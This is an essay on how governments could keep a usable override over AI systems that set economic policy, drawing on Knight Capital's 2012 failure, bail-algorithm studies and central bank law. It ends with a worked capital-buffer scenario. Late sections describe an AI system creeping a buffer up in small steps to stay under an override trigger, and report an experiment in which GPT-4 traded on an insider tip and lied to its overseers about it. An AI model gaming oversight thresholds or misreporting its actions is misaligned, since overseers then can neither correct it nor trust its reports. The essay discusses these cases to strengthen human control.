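Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, issued an order about the firm's 1 August 2012 failure, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

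In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching on Power Peg. A technician forgot to install it on one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about 8:01 | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acts on them |
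| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server begins sending orders without stopping; senior staff see large holdings build up |
| After 9:30 | The technology team looks for the cause while the program keeps trading, and removes the new code from the seven servers that were working |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending orders |

The team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code, which they presumably suspected because it had just gone into use. This made things worse by activating Power Peg on the other seven servers as well. By the end, the program had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, or nearly $150 million a minute in total.

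Knight could have disconnected its own program without anyone's permission. The SEC does not identify which employees could have given the order, but it faults the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting would also have interrupted customers' orders, which seven of the eight servers were handling correctly at first. Employees who did not yet know what was wrong therefore had some reason to look for a repair that would keep the business running.

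Knight's unwanted shares were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

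### Not noticing, not daring and not being able

Before 9:30 that morning, Knight's employees did not notice the problem, despite 97 messages about it. After 9:30 they knew something was wrong but could not stop it in time, because they did not understand the fault and had no agreed point at which to give up on a repair. A louder alarm would have helped them notice the problem but done little to help them stop it.

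In other cases, people notice a bad decision and could reverse it but are afraid to. The best evidence again comes from bail. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that judges feel safer following a recommendation because they can share the blame if the defendant commits another crime.

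A judge who overrides a recommendation may take on more of the blame, much as a minister does by overruling a central bank. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the extra compliance, driven by fear of voters, did not make the judges' decisions noticeably more accurate.

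The AI Act deals mainly with whether overseers can notice a bad decision and reverse it. Article 14 requires systems that people can monitor, understand and stop, and whose decisions they can reverse, but it does not protect overseers if a reversal turns out badly. The "support" and "authority" that Article 26 requires might include such protection, though the text does not say so.

To fix the problem, an agency first has to find out which failure it has, and its records may not show this. If a benefits office accepts every decision its software makes, the staff may be missing the errors, afraid to overrule the software or too busy to reopen a case. They may also agree with the software, just as agreement is one explanation for why governments leave their powers over central banks unused. The Pennsylvania glitch was useful because it put known errors in the workers' caseload. An agency could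 do the same on purpose by including a few wrong recommendations in a trial run, where they could not hurt anyone.

### From single cases to economy-wide policy

Some of this evidence applies to AI policy systems, meaning AI systems that make or carry out public policy decisions with delegated authority. It applies most directly to systems that decide many separate cases, such as benefit claims, and is harder to apply to systems that set an interest rate or a tax rate for everyone.

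The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm should not be applied to central banking at all. The researchers compared tens of thousands of cases and knew within months how most of the released defendants had behaved. A central bank usually makes fewer than a dozen interest rate decisions a year. Economists still disagree about whether James Coyne's policy in Canada was too tight in the 1950s, so they would struggle to say whether a minister had done better than an algorithm.

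Governments also have better conditions for oversight than a bail judge does. A finance ministry has its own economists and forecasts and often several weeks between decisions, and outsiders publish their views on interest rates. Someone would soon notice an obviously strange rate. Speed would be less of a problem than it was for Knight, because the rate changes only every six weeks, but it could become one again if a system traded bonds or currencies on the government's behalf.

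A slow drift would be harder to notice. If a system set rates a quarter of a point too high for three years, each decision would look reasonable and no single one would justify an override. The equivalent in a benefits system is a small error in a rule that affects a million claims. A caseworker who sees thirty of those claims may correct a few without realising that the errors share a cause.

Mistakes in economic policy also vary much more in size than the ones in the earlier arithmetic. Even if nine out of ten government overrides are wrong, they are worthwhile overall if the disaster that the tenth prevents would do more than nine times as much harm as a mistaken override. This supports keeping an override for extreme cases even when the system is usually right, and setting a high threshold for using it. Ministers may overreact as the bail judges did to violent crimes, because they are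 most likely to want an override just after a frightening event.

A mistaken override of economic policy can also do harm that a mistaken bail decision cannot, because it can change what people expect. Defendants do not plan their lives around how often judges overrule an algorithm, but wage-setters and investors would try to predict how often ministers would overrule a system that set interest rates. If they expected ministers to intervene often to keep rates low, inflation would rise for the reason Barro and Gordon gave, whether officials or an AI system normally set the rate.

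The lesson from Pennsylvania probably carries over best to AI policy systems. The call workers caught errors because they had information that did not come from the tool and had learned to do the job without it. A finance ministry that relied on a system's own forecasts to judge its decisions would lack that independent information. It would also lose the experience of setting policy without the system as the officials who had once done so retired.

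## What a usable override of an AI policy system would require

A usable override of an AI system that sets government policy needs eight parts: a trigger that outsiders can check, a named decider, information that does not come only from the system, a fallback policy with staff able to run it, an order that takes technical effect, publication and a vote in the legislature, an expiry date, and rehearsal. The list is inferred from central bank statutes and from the failures of automated systems, though writers on AI and finance have argued for several of them separately.

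### Advice and delegated decisions in late 2026

Central banks use AI mostly for advice. Since late 2022 the European Central Bank (ECB) has used a machine-learning model to help prepare its monetary policy decisions, according to *AI może zmusić banki centralne do ponownego przemyślenia funkcjonowania gospodarki*, an article in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. The ECB's Governing Council still sets the interest rate. The model draws on about 60 indicators of inflation expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025 it indicated that core inflation might be higher than expected, and the final figures were about 0.2 percentage points above the official forecasts.

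Newer tools do more of an analyst's work. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) describes a set of instruction files and standard economic models that an ordinary AI coding agent can use for a central bank's statistical research. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), central banks' economics departments rated AI's effect on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. But a survey by OMFIF, a think tank for central banks, found that AI was not a core part of operations at most central banks, according to NDTV. One participant said that "decisions must remain with people".

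The American bail and child-welfare tools also gave advice that officials could reject, whereas a delegated decision takes effect unless somebody intervenes. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, distinguishes three arrangements: a person makes every decision with AI's help, AI operates under human supervision, or AI acts alone. He places most of the financial sector in the first group, with some movement towards the second.

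Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, doubts that advisory systems will stay advisory. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that officials come to trust an AI system on routine tasks and then give it harder ones, because it is cheap and usually right. The system may also present the policy it recommends as the only alternative to disaster, as human advisers sometimes do. Officials who depend on it for their analysis then have little choice but to accept the recommendation.

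The bail judges show that this is not inevitable, since they rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. But a judge can form an opinion of a defendant from a short report, and doing the same for a whole banking system is much harder. In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) also finds that the distinction between supporting a decision and making one is less reassuring than it looks, because forecasts influence which risks policymakers consider. An override law that covered only systems with formally delegated decisions could therefore miss some of the most important ones.

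Danielsson and Uthemann offer six tests for whether to give a task to AI: how much data exists, whether the rules stay fixed, how clear the objective is, who has the authority to decide, who bears responsibility, and how much harm a mistake would do. Routine forecasting passes most of them, but managing a global banking crisis fails all six. The typical OECD country suffers a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, each crisis differs from the last, and politicians often change the rules during it.

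A later paper, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025), calls the result "wrong-way risk", meaning that AI is least reliable when the decision matters most. The lesson of the bail study is weaker for crises because that study covered thousands of similar cases. Officials have little experience of crises either, but they can sometimes invent a policy that no past data would suggest, as Sweden's government did in 1992 when it began splitting failing banks into good and bad parts.

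### The trigger and the decider

A law on AI systems could base the override on conditions that anyone can check against a record, such as a policy change above a stated size, corrupted input data, or a large gap between the system's decision and an independent estimate. Section 19 of Britain's Bank of England Act 1998 requires "extreme economic circumstances" but leaves the Treasury to judge whether they exist. Knight Capital's staff had no agreed point at which to disconnect a faulty program.

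A precise trigger is easier to avoid, however. Danielsson similarly warns that traders' AI systems could exploit badly designed rules for emergency lending that starts automatically once market prices fall by a set amount. A vague trigger is harder to exploit, but it lets ministers intervene whenever they dislike a decision. Requiring both a measurable condition and a written finding of serious harm would reduce the risk of such interventions, but the measurable condition could still be avoided.

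The law must also name the person who decides. In 2007 Alistair Darling had to ask officials whether he could give the Bank of England an order at all. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies ideas from political theory to a hypothetical superintelligent authority. It argues that the power to override must belong to identifiable human institutions, and that using it must not require abilities greater than theirs. An override would fail the second condition if the minister needed the supplier's engineers to explain every decision.

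One minister can act quickly but may have a stake in the result, as India's government did when it owned the banks that wanted lighter rules. A committee is more careful but slower. The law could let a duty official suspend a decision for a day but allow only the minister to replace it. Germany once separated these powers by letting its government delay a Bundesbank decision for two weeks but not choose the interest rate.

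### Information from outside the system

To have the kind of independent information that helped Pennsylvania's call workers, a finance ministry would need figures collected directly from banks or employers, and staff who could make their own estimate before seeing the system's answer.

Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities take advice from several AI suppliers on important questions of financial stability and use different systems from the banks they supervise. If the regulator and a bank rely on the same model, neither may notice its mistakes. A second system is useful only if it has different data or a different design. Officials still have to decide which system to believe when the two conflict.

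The ECB's experience shows that the independent estimate can be the wrong one. If the model had been setting policy in 2025 and ministers had overridden it because its inflation forecast was higher than the official one, they would have sided with the less accurate forecast. Outside information therefore gives the decider a reason to investigate, but is not enough on its own to justify an override.

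The BIS, which central banks own, recommends that they adapt their existing "three lines of defence" to AI. In that model, the staff who run a process, a separate risk team and the internal auditors all check it. These checks would supply some of the information, but all three groups work for the institution that chose the system, and it may be reluctant to admit that it chose badly.

### A fallback policy and people who can run it

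When Britain's Treasury gives the Bank of England a direction, it must tell the Bank what to do, and the Bank still has the staff to do it. Switching off an AI system doesn't tell anyone what to do instead. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that authorities could come to depend on a system so much that turning it off would be too dangerous, because nobody else could take over its functions.

The simplest fallback is to freeze the last setting. This works for a capital requirement that can safely stay the same for a month, but not for a program that trades bonds, because freezing it may leave the government with large holdings that nobody is managing. A published formula, such as the Taylor rule for a system that sets interest rates, is more flexible. But in August 2000 that rule gave Japan a rate close to zero, and economists still disagreed about what the central bank should do. Overrides are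 most likely in unusual conditions, when people will have to take over from the formula.

Those people need practice. Danielsson warns that automation can hollow out junior risk and operations jobs in banks, which weakens oversight over time, and the same could happen in a ministry. Keeping a full team in reserve would cost much of what the system saves. It would be cheaper to have a small team make the decision itself in one month of every quarter, without seeing the system's output first. This would maintain the team's skills and produce the independent estimate.

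### An order that takes technical effect

A central bank's officials can carry out a government direction themselves, but an order to an AI system has no effect until someone changes the software or cuts its connection to the outside world. Rost therefore considers a legal power alone insufficient and wants a technical guarantee that an AI authority can be corrected or shut down.

Section 19 suspends the Bank's statutory objective while a direction is in force. An order to an AI system should likewise remove the system's permission to act on the matter in dispute. If engineers changed only the output, the system would keep its objective and permission and could reverse the change the next time it ran.

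In 1957, Peter Thorneycroft's power over the Bank of England did not extend to the commercial banks. A minister overriding an AI system could also face this problem, because other systems may already have acted on its announcement by the time the minister stops it. Danielsson notes that a shutdown is harder when several AI systems interact across institutions, and that shutting them down could cause more disruption than it prevents.

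A stop control also creates a security risk, because anyone who steals access to it can halt public policy. Requiring two officials to approve each use reduces that risk but adds delay, which would be tolerable for a system that sets taxes but probably ruinous for one that trades every second. For very fast systems, fixed limits on what the program can do in an hour offer better protection than any override. These limits have to stop the program automatically, which Knight's did not.

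### Publication, approval and expiry

India's government can direct the Reserve Bank without telling the public, and outsiders still have to infer that it issued no direction in 2018. A minister who overrides an AI system should therefore publish the order and the reasons for it at once. Mustacchi suggests that when AI plays a material part in an analysis, institutions should record what the system produced, who reviewed it, which limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it.

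Under Australia's law, Parliament also receives the central bank's side of the argument. An AI system cannot reliably provide such a statement, because the explanations it gives afterwards are what Danielsson calls partial and often incorrect. The regulator's staff should therefore write the opposing statement from the record. Publishing the reasons in full could cause harm if they named a weak bank, so the law could allow a short delay for such details, but not for the order itself.

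Requiring legislative approval before an override slows it down. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their 2025 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann expect events that once took days or weeks to unfold in minutes or hours. They want central banks to commit in advance to emergency lending that starts automatically, because waiting for human approval might make a crisis worse. This is a theoretical prediction, but if it is even roughly right, a parliamentary vote before an override would come too late. It is better to follow section 19, under which ministers act first and the legislature decides soon afterwards whether the action stands. Unlike section 19, an AI statute should count recess days towards the legislature's deadline.

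The case for putting an expiry date on an override comes from the United States, where the Treasury kept wartime limits on the interest rates it paid on its debt for more than five years after the Second World War ended. Garicano (2026), in *Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence*, likewise warns that emergency tools become permanent. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes an expiry date for the AI system's own authority, which would end unless someone renewed it.

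Ending an override is more complicated for an AI system than for a committee. When a Treasury direction to the Bank of England lapses, power returns to committee members who know why the Treasury intervened and can reconsider. An AI system that hadn't been repaired would probably repeat the disputed decision once the override ended. The minister's policy should therefore expire quickly, but the system should regain its authority only after independent testers have approved it. Because a minister who controlled the testers could keep the system switched off for years, the legislature should set a date by which it must vote either to restore the system or to end the delegation.

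### Rehearsal

No government has put a direction into effect under the override clauses in Britain, Canada, Australia or India, so their officials have no past cases to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing public-sector AI in tabletop exercises, in which the system responds to an imagined crisis. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), where both are researchers, points to a 2024 Bank of England exercise that let financial firms change their strategies as a simulated shock developed. Neither proposal concerns overrides, but a government could use the same format to test whether the minister can be reached by telephone and the stop control works.

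Rehearsing the override on a copy of the system is safe but may miss a fault in the override's connections to the real system. A live test would find the fault but might alarm investors. Officials could reduce that risk by announcing the date in advance. Developers should also keep records of rehearsals out of the system's training data, so that it cannot learn from them exactly what makes officials intervene.

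### Where the comparison with central banks fails

Comparing AI policy systems to central banks is reasonable. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law because it already governs agencies that know more than the legislatures that created them and may depart from their original goals. Central banks fit that description, but the laws that govern them also rely on facts about people.

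Central bankers obey the law or resign, and they do so in public. James Coyne published his letters to the finance minister, and Viral Acharya gave a lecture. Informal pressure on a central bank works only if the bank gives way, but someone may change an AI system's direction by editing its instructions or objective, and the system will not object. A minister who got an engineer to give employment slightly more weight in the system's objective would have a lower interest rate without an order, a resignation or a leak.

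The best protection would be to treat any change to the system's objective as an override, subject to the same publication and vote. The regulator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the approved version, a short code computed from its files that changes if anyone alters them. Outside auditors could then check that the system in use was the approved version. This would be harder if a foreign company ran the system. The Systemic Risk Centre doubts that an authority can sufficiently control a supplier outside its jurisdiction.

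Wilkins (2026), in *Central Bank Independence*, defines independence as operational freedom to pursue a public mandate, "paired with hard accountability". An AI system can have that freedom, but punishment works differently for it, so someone else has to be held accountable. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) contrasts an AI system with a scientist, who knows that today's actions can affect their own future. When an AI system causes harm, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. Danielsson makes the same point about regulation, arguing that the threat of prison or a lost bonus does not deter AI.

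A minister would probably face a smaller political penalty for overruling an AI system than for overruling a central bank. A Canadian governor would probably resign over a directive, but nobody resigns when a minister overrules software, and voters may even approve. Lohmann's model implies that an override does harm if the penalty for using it is too small, so a law on AI systems would have to create some of that penalty through publicity and votes.

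The central bank in her model avoids an override by moving towards the government's view. An AI system might also learn to avoid overrides, but with a worse result. Suppose the law allows an override when the system changes a capital requirement by more than half a percentage point in a week. A system whose training counted overrides as failures could raise the requirement by 0.4 points a week for five weeks, a total of two points, without ever meeting the condition for an override. Because training favours whatever avoids the penalty, this could happen without any wish to deceive. Counting all changes over a longer period would close this gap, but others would probably remain.

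The people who run an override should not rely on the AI system's own account of what it has done, because a system that acts outside its authorised scope may also lie about it. In an experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann describe, researchers told GPT-4, then a leading language model, that insider trading was unacceptable and gave it an illegal tip about a share. GPT-4 traded on the tip and lied to its overseers about having done so. This was one experiment with an old model, so it does not show how often this would happen in government.

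### A disputed capital buffer

A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before depositors lose anything. Regulators can require extra capital, called a countercyclical buffer, which banks build up in good times and draw on in bad ones. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Under the international Basel III rules, banks normally get up to a year to meet an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately.

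Suppose a country lets an AI system change this buffer with as little as two days' notice, in case a crisis develops quickly. The country's banks have risk-weighted assets of $1,000 billion. They must hold capital worth 10% of that, including a buffer of 1%, and they hold $104 billion. Property prices then fall sharply, and the system raises the buffer to 2%.

The banks now need $110 billion of capital, $6 billion more than they have. If they can't raise the difference in two days, they can meet the requirement only by cutting their risk-weighted assets by $55 billion, to about $945 billion. Falling short would restrict their dividends and bonuses, which gives managers a strong reason to stop lending.

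The system's instructions were to minimise bank failures, and a bank is safer if it lends less in a slump. The instructions included nothing about the firms that would lose their credit. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a similar case, in which a program called EURISKO won a naval wargame in the 1980s partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. The rules allowed this, but any admiral would have known, without being told, not to do it.

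The country's override law covers all eight requirements.

| Requirement | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Changes of more than half a percentage point in total within 90 days, and a written finding of serious harm |
| Decider | The finance minister or a named deputy; a duty official can suspend a decision for 24 hours |
| Information | An estimate by the regulator's staff, using figures they collect from banks |
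| Fallback | The last undisputed buffer, until a committee of five officials takes over |
| Technical effect | Banks must follow a public register, and the regulator can withdraw the system's permission to change it |
| Publication and approval | The order and reasons within three hours, and a vote within seven days even during a recess |
| Expiry | The order lapses after 30 days unless the legislature renews it; the system returns only after independent tests |
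| Rehearsal | Twice a year, on a copy of the register |

The system announces the increase early on a Monday.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 06:00 | The system raises the buffer from 1% to 2%, with effect from 06:00 on Wednesday |
| 06:05 | The size of the change sets off an alert to the duty official |
| 06:30 | The duty official suspends the increase for 24 hours |
| 07:00 to 10:30 | Staff telephone the largest banks, two of which plan to stop new business loans; the staff's own estimate of the right buffer is between 0.5% and 1% |
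| 11:00 | The minister receives a two-page note and consults the head of the regulator, who thinks the system may be right about the coming losses |
| 13:00 | The minister makes the written finding and signs an order to keep the buffer at 1% |
| 13:10 | Two officials withdraw the system's permission to change the register, and a third checks that banks are receiving the 1% figure |
| 15:00 | The regulator publishes the order, the minister's reasons, its head's doubts and the record of the system's decision |
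| Tuesday, 09:00 | The committee of five takes over and begins daily reviews |
| By the next Monday | The legislature votes on the order |

The minister does not need to be sure that the system is wrong. Suppose a mistaken increase would cost the economy $8 billion in lost output, while blocking a justified one for a year would cost $24 billion in bank failures. If p is the probability that the increase is a mistake, a one-year override is worthwhile only if 8p is greater than 24(1 − p), so p must be above three quarters. If delaying a justified increase by 30 days costs only $4 billion, and the committee can find out within that time who is right, p only needs to be above one third. An override that expires sooner is therefore more usable, because it does less damage if the minister is wrong.

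The weakest point in the timetable is the half hour before the suspension. Banks have already read the announcement, and some may cut lending because they now expect large losses themselves. They will still know the forecast after the minister cancels the requirement. Delaying the publication of each large change by an hour would help more than having the minister act faster.

If the legislature rejects the order, the buffer should not automatically rise to 2%, because legislators may dislike the minister's choice and still distrust the system. They would need to vote separately on the 1% buffer and on who should set it next.

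### Too easy to use, or too hard

Critics could object, along the lines of the inflation-bias argument, that a law like this destroys the benefit of delegation. Banks would lobby the minister after every increase, and might build up less capital in the first place if they expected to win.

The law can meet part of this objection by making some overrides harder than others. Lobbying is most dangerous in a boom, when banks want lower buffers and losses seem remote. The law could let a minister hold the buffer steady for 30 days, as in the example, but require a vote in advance to set it below the system's figure during a boom. Publishing each override would also help, because voters and investors could see whether a minister was blocking every increase. These measures would not stop a government that wanted weak banking rules and had a loyal majority, but such a government could also repeal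 the delegation.

The opposite objection is that nobody will ever use a power surrounded by conditions, just as nobody has used section 19 or Canada's directive. This may not matter much with a central bank, because its officials may moderate their decisions to avoid a confrontation. It would be unwise to count on that from an AI system. An unused power has no effect on a system that takes no account of a possible override, and a system that does take account of one may avoid meeting the conditions for an override while still causing the harm it was meant to prevent.

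An official can use a power to suspend a decision for a day without accusing anyone of failure or taking over the policy, so people may use it often enough to stay competent. But a nervous official may suspend every large decision, making the one-day delay routine. The regulator should publish how often officials suspend decisions and how many of the suspended decisions the minister later lets stand. If the minister lets nearly all of them stand, the threshold for suspension is probably too low. If officials suspend nothing for years, the regulator should insert a wrong decision into a rehearsal and see whether anyone stops it.
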